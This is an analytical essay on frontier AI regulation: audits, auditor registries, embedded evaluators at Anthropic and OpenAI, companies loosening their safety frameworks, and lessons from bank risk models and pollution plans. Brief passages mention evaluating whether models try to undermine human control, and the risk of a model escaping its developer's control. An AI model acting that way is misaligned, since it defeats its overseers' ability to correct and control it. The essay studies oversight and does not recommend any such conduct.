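California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to retain a third-party auditor each year to examine whether they complied with the law. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material when needed. The lead auditor would have signed a report that listed any breaches and assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance had real authority. The public would have received a redacted copy of the report, and the attorney general could have requested the full version. A state agency would have written the detailed rules for auditors.

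SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm. This would have given auditors a standard beyond the company's own promises, but "reasonable care" is vague, and auditors would have had to interpret it before any court did.

Someone must also keep out incompetent auditors. In autumn 2026, California enacted laws that, according to Crowell & Moring, create a process for validating AI auditors. The idea of a registry comes from AB 1405. The 2025 version of that bill would have required auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency before carrying out AI audits required by state law. The agency would have published their details and taken reports of misconduct from the public. The bill would also have barred auditors from knowingly misrepresenting their findings.

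Such a registry lets customers find out who an auditor is and whether others have complained. It doesn't show that the auditor is competent unless the state also examines candidates or inspects their work, as the accounting board does. It also doesn't create demand for auditors, because SB 53 lets developers decide how much, if at all, to use third parties.

Under SB 813, a more ambitious bill introduced in California in 2025, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications. Each body would have needed a plan for keeping the risks of the models it certified at an acceptable level, and the attorney general could have withdrawn its designation. The original version of the bill would have rewarded developers for taking part by letting them use the certificate as a defence in court if a certified model injured somebody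 or damaged property.

This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification. But the defence helps a developer most when the certifier has made a mistake, and the injured person then bears the loss. Requiring companies to be certified would have brought them into the scheme without taking anything from the people they harm.

The idea for such bodies comes from Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one, so the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks the regulators and revokes the licences of those that fall short. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would be choosing a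 regulator.

Under this scheme, private regulators can pay for scarce experts and change their methods faster than a legislature can. But developers also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, and the government has to prevent this by checking each regulator's results. For frequent harms such as fraud, officials could compare the number of cases among each regulator's clients.

For rare disasters, officials would have almost no outcomes to compare. Suppose the clients of a lax regulator face a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and those of a strict one face a 0.1 per cent chance. The lax regulator has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years, and the strict one has a 99 per cent chance. Their records would probably look the same, even though the lax regulator's clients are ten times as dangerous, and the lax regulator, being cheaper, would probably have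 won most of the business. Officials would have to judge the regulators by their methods, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to let them do without. They would face the same difficulty with the licensed verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Most of these proposals let the company choose and pay its auditor. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Starting in the 1990s, Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

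*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated the measurements at some plants unannounced, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

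Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings fell just under the limit, which faulty equipment would not easily explain. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they inspected then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

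That last result matters for AI because honest reports led the plants to change their practices. But the plants also had reason to fear the regulator, which could order them to close. Honest reports to someone with no power give less reason to expect improvement.

The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change had the most effect. The auditors were also measuring something that a second technician could measure again. An AI regulator could copy this check for part of an audit by having another team rerun a sample of the tests. It would be harder to check a judgement that Birch's thresholds are sensible, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has the most room to be lenient in such judgements.

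Central assignment would nevertheless be easy to write into an AI law. Developers would pay a levy, and an agency would appoint their auditors. Because there are so few developers, the main difficulty would be finding enough qualified auditors without ties to any of them.

### What the embedded evaluators have been given

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators work inside a company for a time, with access to its systems. The promise responds to a weakness in older tests, which outsiders often ran on a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development,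 and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

Anthropic acted first, announcing its arrangement with the outside evaluator METR in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. Six people from METR received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover.

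Few others have access on these terms. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the biological and chemical chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest level of access.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. But Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for that work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic. But a group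 of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. US rules already bar financial auditors from material business relationships with their clients.

OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
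- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, as it explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported, so its work is closer to consulting than to an audit.

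Altman had spoken of "employee-like access", and several researchers think OpenAI has fallen well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give an employee with bad news good reason to keep quiet.

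Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to the publication terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That right is valuable because it at least lets readers see where the gaps are.

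OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It presented the programme as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that OpenAI has met those commitments while breaking Altman's pledge. If he is right, a developer could satisfy a statute that copied the accord's third layer by using assessors who can't speak freely to the staff.

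### Whether auditors can keep up

METR's work with Anthropic shows what outsiders can find when they have enough access. In a separate project that began before the September pledges, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

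Here an outsider, METR, did more than check whether Anthropic had followed its procedure. It reviewed the company's judgement and partly disagreed with it. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and defended them on the ground that the details could help other developers go faster. He may well be right, but a public authority with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version. That would protect the secrets and still let somebody outside the company check METR's work.

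METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. A yearly audit would often lag further behind, and if development is now twice as fast, each audit has twice as much change to cover. A law could instead require an audit whenever a company starts a much larger training run or gives a model new access to its internal systems. Embedded evaluators suit such a rule because they already work inside the company.

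There are also very few of them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and has been looking into Anthropic's incidents. If a future oversight board suspended METR for bad work, as the accounting board can suspend an audit firm, two of the largest developers would lose an evaluator at the same time.

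## How companies influence the rules and revise their promises

Developers have helped shape most of the rules that auditors can hold them to, first by writing their own frameworks and then by lobbying over the statutes that refer to those frameworks. Some of the people who promoted the first frameworks hoped from the start that they would lead to law.

### Frameworks as trial versions of law

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that such policies would make effective regulation more likely. Officials could use companies' existing practices to inform or justify rules, and they would have a text to improve step by step. Companies would gain experience with procedures that a law might later require. He didn't think voluntary policies could replace laws,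 because some companies would never adopt such policies, oversight would be poor, and the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" about the policies if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

Holden Karnofsky made a similar case in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment. He described "if-then commitments", under which a company must have certain safeguards in place if its model has a certain dangerous ability, and delays the model until it does. In his main example, the ability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company could then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain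 them. Companies would try out such rules and learn which tests and safeguards are practical, and regulators could later enforce the rules. Karnofsky also thought that both people who saw the danger as close and people who saw it as remote could accept these commitments, since the second group would expect them to require little beyond testing.

A reader of Christiano's essay objected that companies would lobby governments to enforce Anthropic's scheme, and that this would distract from other policies and create a false appearance of safety. A critic returned to the objection in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Karnofsky, who had led the rewriting of the policy, the critic argued that people worried about AI had made the wrong choice about three years earlier, when they could have pressed lawmakers for direct limits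 on training. The critic guessed that 60 per cent of their money and talent had gone instead into if-then commitments, with tests to supply the conditions and company policies to supply the responses. Another participant thought this was overstated.

Karnofsky's best reply was that the alternative had done worse. He saw much less political will to slow AI than he had hoped for, and even less support for an immediate pause. By contrast, California's SB 53 and the European code contain a good deal of the framework idea. The critic answered that support for direct measures takes time to build, that SB 1047 had contained serious liability rules, and that nobody had worked out how to tie legal duties to capability test results. One defender of the policies conceded that the case for them had depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

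That last judgement was too pessimistic, since Illinois passed its law a few months later and a bill in Congress would require frameworks. But the critic has a point about what passed. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but doesn't itself specify which safeguards any ability requires. The format of the company documents became law in the United States, but companies still set the if-then rules that Karnofsky wanted to test. The European code comes closer to imposing such a rule, because its signatories may not proceed when they find a risk unacceptable.

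It's much harder to say whether the same effort would have won stricter laws. The California legislature passed SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it, so strict rules had some chance in 2024. But industry strongly opposed the bill, and more campaigning might only have provoked more opposition.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the European code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators in 2025. Under all nine, developers write a safety framework, assess risks, take measures to reduce them, and publish the framework in some form. Anthropic's proposal and the Seoul commitments were the least demanding. Among the state bills, the strictest failed, and milder ones that resembled industry practice became law.

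California shows the change most clearly, because the same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both of its bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (enacted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down a model and its derivatives completely | No such duty |
| Outside review | Yearly third-party audit | The company discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk of critical harm | The company's own framework |
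| Who has duties | Developers, operators of computing clusters, auditors | Developers |
| Damage that counts | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

Legislators revived outside review in July 2025 by adding it to SB 53, but removed it before the final text. Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, protected whistleblowers, and would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but none of these provisions made it into the signed law. CSIS thinks SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect," with other states moving quickly toward California's milder law once California had settled on it.

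Three explanations are possible. The companies may have captured the process, getting rules that serve them at the public's expense. Legislators may have compromised to get something passed, or they may have learned that the dropped provisions wouldn't work.

Learning explains the least about the change from SB 1047 to SB 53. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 also puts its main duties on the largest developers, which it selects by revenue. An earlier draft would have had the attorney general propose ways to deal with smaller developers if they turned out to be dangerous, but legislators cut that provision. Newsom also commissioned an expert report, which suggested protecting whistleblowers and having third parties conduct evaluations. SB 53 protects whistleblowers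 but leaves third-party evaluation optional.

The case for capture is stronger, since most of the changes favoured developers, and CSIS reports fierce opposition to outside evaluation in New York. But Illinois does not fit this explanation well. On 26 May 2026, NetChoice argued on behalf of the technology industry in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that companies could not comply with a compulsory audit because the field has no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. The Illinois House passed the bill the next day (Perlo, *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*, 2026). Audits begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), which leaves some time to develop the methods.

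The record best fits a compromise, though one in which the companies had more bargaining power. Even the Illinois audit is milder than the one in SB 1047. It checks whether companies comply with "their own standards", in the words of *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), whereas an auditor under SB 1047 would have been able to measure them against a duty of reasonable care.

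### Bills and frameworks that companies write

After commenting on other people's bills, Anthropic wrote its own in autumn 2026. It confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft among members of Congress, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported. Much of the draft resembles the state laws. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result.

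The draft would also let the government stop a model, which SB 53 doesn't, but only in narrow circumstances. There must be a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal body could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act first, with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days.

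Export restrictions halted access to two of Anthropic's models from 12 to 30 June 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Anthropic's draft bill would probably make another such halt harder. That may be good policy, because a government can misuse the power to switch off a company's product. But the draft's "imminent" standard is hard to meet when nobody can measure the danger well. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level, and it called the evidence preliminary. A judge with the same evidence might well have refused an order.

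The draft bill is also narrower than Anthropic's June proposals, at least as Khan describes them. Khan compares the proposals to aviation rules and says they would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed testing. Anthropic, however, told reporters that the bill represents its June framework. In June the company wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so its defenders have to show that it is strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

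OpenAI has mostly backed laws that others wrote. It endorsed SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). A few weeks earlier, it had supported another Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reported. The two positions are consistent, because a framework law mostly enforces what a company has chosen to promise, whereas a company can be held liable even if it promised nothing.

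OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows what a company writes when it knows that a state will enforce the text. OpenAI published it on 28 May, the day after the Illinois vote. It is the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of its European framework. In some ways the laws made OpenAI promise more. The document covers harmful manipulation, which the voluntary Preparedness Framework doesn't track. It also treats a risk as severe at about 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, while the voluntary framework's threshold is thousands of deaths.

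But the consequences are softer. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the definition of "Critical" almost word for word for its highest cyber tier, but omits the requirement to halt further development. OpenAI promises only that, as with any model, it will not deploy one whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until further safeguards reduce that risk. OpenAI also "may solicit" the views of outside experts. The public text sets no tiers for manipulation and describes the approach as exploratory.

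In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's law by failing to follow its Preparedness Framework. Anyone making that accusation now would first have to show that the newer, looser document contains the same promise. The attorney general could still argue that a broken promise in the voluntary framework misled the public.

### What it costs to break a promise

A company can have honest reasons for writing loosely, such as a science that changes every few months. It also has a financial reason once the state enforces what it writes. Suppose a developer has promised four weeks of outside testing and wants to release its model after three. If it considers only money, it keeps the promise when

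*p* × *F* > *D*

where *D* is what a week's delay costs, *F* is the size of the fine, and *p* is the chance of having to pay it.

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year in June 2025, or $192 million a week, and has grown since. If holding back one new model for a week costs only 5 per cent of June's weekly revenue, because customers keep paying for the older models, then *D* is $9.6 million. The true figure could be much higher if a rival launches first and keeps the customers.

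California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Even if the company were certain to pay it, the fine would be about a tenth of the $9.6 million the delay costs, so on these numbers the company releases early. The European ceiling of 3 per cent of turnover comes to $300 million. With a fine that large, the promise is worth keeping if the chance of being fined is above 3.2 per cent (9.6 ÷ 300). If a typical fine is a tenth of the ceiling, the chance has to be above 32 per cent.

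The European percentages stay the same as the company grows, because the cost of delay and the maximum fine both rise with revenue. California's cap is fixed, so for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the week's delay would cost 48 times the maximum fine there. The comparison overstates the threat of a European fine, because breaking a promise does not in itself infringe the AI Act.

A company that breaks its promises risks more than fines. A court order that keeps a model off the market cancels what the company gained by releasing it early, and can last much longer than a week. Under SB 53 the attorney general can seek only civil penalties, but he is also asking for an injunction in his public nuisance suit against OpenAI. Damage to a company's reputation can matter more than a fine or a court order. A developer that businesses trust with their data, or one about to sell shares, could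 lose far more than a million dollars from a proven breach. But outsiders have to be able to prove the breach, so a vague promise protects a company's reputation as much as it protects the company in court.

Whistleblowers make proof more likely, which raises *p* in the formula. Illinois lets employees use the attorney general's existing hotline for workplace complaints, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. In California, a higher *p* changes little by itself, because the fine would be too small even if it were certain. Employees there have more effect by giving customers, journalists or a court in another lawsuit the evidence they lack.

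The company can also avoid the choice between delay and breach by changing its promise before it acts, as Alder could have done.

### How the promises have held up

Anthropic made an early change of this kind in October 2024. It admitted that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline, said the extra days had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months. Rushed testing is a real problem, and hardly anyone would consider a three-day delay dangerous to the public. But under a framework law, the delay would have been a breach, and the longer interval would have made the next such delay lawful.

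Removing the pause was far more serious. Under the first version of the policy, the safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 dropped this requirement in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were released before the results came in. One company alone might be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards, and RAND considers its own highest level of security "currently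 not possible". The federal government had also shifted its focus to competitiveness and had little interest in safety rules. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's blunter, commercial reason, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund point to another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This is the same incentive as in the calculation above, and it arose without any law or fine.

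Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to see it more favourably, though they still thought it made a dangerous release more likely. They reasoned that Anthropic could pause alone and fall behind, keep the promise but use an exception to get out of it, or drop it openly and explain why, and they preferred the last option. Many outsiders were more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, the critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast, and added that people who can change a commitment at will have not committed to anything. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically, and that he had seen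 few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

Competition explains the change better than fear of SB 53 does. The law had taken effect only weeks before, but it probably wasn't the reason, because Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework and California doesn't enforce the pause promise. Anthropic's policy had also long allowed for competition. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. By the second version, Anthropic could do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change won't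 meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Karnofsky had recommended such escape clauses in 2024 so that careful companies wouldn't lose to careless ones. That is a fair reason to include one in a voluntary policy. Under a framework law, however, the clause becomes part of the document the state enforces, so a company that uses it is still complying. One developer's carelessness then lowers what the law requires of the others. A minimum standard that binds every developer would remove the need for the clause.

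The companies' broader record is mixed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and afterwards. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. The study counted only public disclosures, so a company that scored zero may still have been protecting its weights. Companies have good reason to keep security details private, but promises that outsiders cannot check are a poor starting point for a law.

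Developers sometimes restrict a model's release without a binding promise to do so. In April 2026, two months after it removed the pause, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. CSIS counts this as consistent with the Seoul commitments, but points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to do it and that another company might have decided differently.

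### When courts accept the structure as compliance

Even if a case reaches court, the judge may too easily accept a company's internal policies and procedures as compliance with the law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found this in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity policies, complaint procedures and special offices. Personnel managers and lawyers came to treat these as compliance, and judges eventually did too.

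*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over the period, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most often when the plaintiff had little clout and when the case depended on something about the employer that a judge could not observe directly.

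The safety of an AI model is very hard to observe directly. A developer sued over a disaster could show the judge a framework, a safety committee, a responsible officer and a clean audit report. Birch could have all of these and still spend only an afternoon testing its models, because they might all be real without ever having changed a decision.

The problem is worse under SB 53 than under the Civil Rights Act. Congress had banned discrimination itself, so a judge who looked past the complaints office could still find a breach, whereas SB 53 gives a judge nothing to enforce beyond Birch's framework. The risk that Edelman described is greater under the general laws on negligence and nuisance and under Europe's Article 55, because these give a court a standard to apply, and the court could accept a well-organised safety department as a substitute for meeting it. Legislators can guard against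 this by writing into the law that a framework or an audit is evidence of care but never proof of it.

### Making promises harder to weaken

Requiring minimum contents addresses the incentive most directly. If the law requires at least four weeks of outside testing, a company gains nothing by writing "a suitable period". In a statement on complying with SB 53, Anthropic itself called for a federal law with minimum standards, though "flexible, lightweight" ones, and for making it illegal to lie about following a framework. NetChoice's complaint about audits applies to minimums too, since someone has to know what good testing is before they can require it. Legislators can still start with what is easy to specify, such as who must test, for how long, with what access, and who signs the decision.

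Companies need to be free to change their frameworks above the minimum, but a law can treat changes that loosen a framework differently from those that tighten it. A stricter rule could take effect at once. If a change removes a test, raises a threshold, lengthens an interval or makes a duty optional, the company would first have to submit it to the regulator, which would have perhaps 30 days to object. The old text would still apply to any model already in testing, so a company couldn't shorten the tests halfway through because a rival had announced a launch.

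Such a review needn't prevent companies from changing their frameworks. A sensible official would probably have allowed Anthropic's move from three months to six, since the reason was good. The removal of the pause would have been a much harder decision, but at least someone outside the company would have taken part in it. However, a company that expects trouble when it loosens a rule will hesitate to write a strict one, so the review works only if frameworks must also meet minimum content requirements.

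The simplest remedy is to require companies to publish their reasons for changing a framework. California already requires this for material changes, but only after they are made. Publishing the reasons beforehand would be more useful because others could still respond before the change was made. Companies should also publish the evidence for the change and a marked-up copy of the text, which Anthropic already provides for most of its revisions. In explaining version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic disclosed information legislators badly needed, namely that it had tested its models for dangerous biological knowledge and could no longer tell whether they had crossed the threshold.

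## What happened when other industries' internal systems became regulation

The first framework law for AI took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early to tell whether developers will weaken their documents in response. Other industries have a longer record. Regulators have relied on banks' own risk models, factories' pollution plans, an aircraft maker's engineers and oil companies' safety arguments, and researchers and official inquiries have examined the results.

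### Banks' own risk models

A bank lends money from depositors, other creditors and its shareholders. Regulators call the shareholders' money capital. Shareholders lose first when borrowers default, so a bank with more capital can absorb larger losses before it fails. But governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue banks, so shareholders don't bear the full cost of a failure and have a reason to put in too little capital.

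Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, set minimum capital by broad category of loan. An ordinary company loan required capital equal to 8 per cent of the loan, whether the company was sound or struggling. A bank could therefore earn more interest by lending to a riskier company without needing more capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to remove this incentive to take risks. Large banks already used statistical models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. Under Basel II, if supervisors approved a bank's models, it could put these estimates into an official formula that determined its minimum capital.

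Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a company. The formula turns the estimated probability of default into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted amount. The figures below use Basel II's standard assumptions that the bank loses 45 per cent of the loan if the company defaults and that the loan runs for two and a half years.

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital needed |
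|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 92 per cent | €7.4 million |
| 0.5 per cent | 70 per cent | €5.6 million |
| 0.25 per cent | 49 per cent | €4.0 million |

If the bank lowers its estimate of a company's chance of defaulting within a year from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it needs a quarter less capital for the loan and can make about a third more such loans with the same capital. A supervisor can't tell from one loan which estimate was right, since the company will very probably survive the year either way. For 1,000 such companies, the lower estimate implies five defaults and the higher one ten, but if ten default, the bank could blame the extra five on a bad year.

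Supervisors required a bank to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model measured risk well. The bank then had to check the model every year and adjust it if the estimates didn't match actual defaults. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, far more than a supervisor could easily examine.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used the slow pace of approval to test the banks' estimates. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirements depended on its estimates for some loans but not for others, though it reported estimates for both. A company might also have borrowed from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new system. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but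 only that bank could hold less capital by giving a low estimate.

The data came from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 chose to use their own models, and those banks made about half of the loans. For the same company in the same year, their risk estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when required capital depended on them, which reduced that requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

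The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent. The banks charged higher interest on these loans than on those still under the old rules, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Banks that were short of capital, and so gained most from low estimates, tended to report lower estimates than other banks for the same company.

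For loans made in the year after the reform, the banks' estimates fell short of actual defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than for loans made in the year before it. The banks don't seem to have simply altered their figures, because the estimate for an existing loan did not fall when the loan moved to the new system, and Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. They compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

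The study period, which ended in 2012, includes a financial crisis in which many forecasts were too optimistic, but that doesn't explain why two banks disagreed about the same company in the same year. The 45 banks also increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others. Behn and colleagues did not weigh this against the loss of safety, so the study doesn't show whether Basel II did more harm than good. The underestimates were smaller for the few companies with an outside credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's figure with the rating.

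The Basel Committee, which writes these agreements, kept the models but restricted them in 2017. A bank must eventually hold at least 72.5 per cent of the capital that the standard rules would require, however low its own estimates are. A bank that would need €8 billion under those rules must therefore hold at least €5.8 billion. The committee also raised the lowest default probability a bank may assume for a company, and it stopped banks from using their own estimates of how much they would lose if a large company defaulted. The European Union is phasing in the 72.5 per cent minimum until 2030, more than two decades after Germany let banks use the models.

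### Factories' own pollution plans

In the early 1990s, fourteen US states required industrial plants to plan how they would reduce their use of toxic chemicals. A plant had to examine where it used or released them and look for ways to use less. Texas still has such a law. Companies there keep a five-year plan on site and send the state a summary and a signed certificate that the plan is complete and correct, according to *Pollution Prevention (P2) Planning*, a guide from the state's environmental agency, TCEQ. The planning laws let each plant decide which of its ideas to carry out.

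Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at plants subject to planning laws with changes at plants that were not. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's progress report on the research project, says the comparison covered just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to change their processes to generate less pollution. They cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) more than comparable plants, as Coglianese and Nash reported in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, from a conference where Bennear presented the result. The effect seems to have been temporary. In later accounts of the study, Coglianese described it as fading after about six years.

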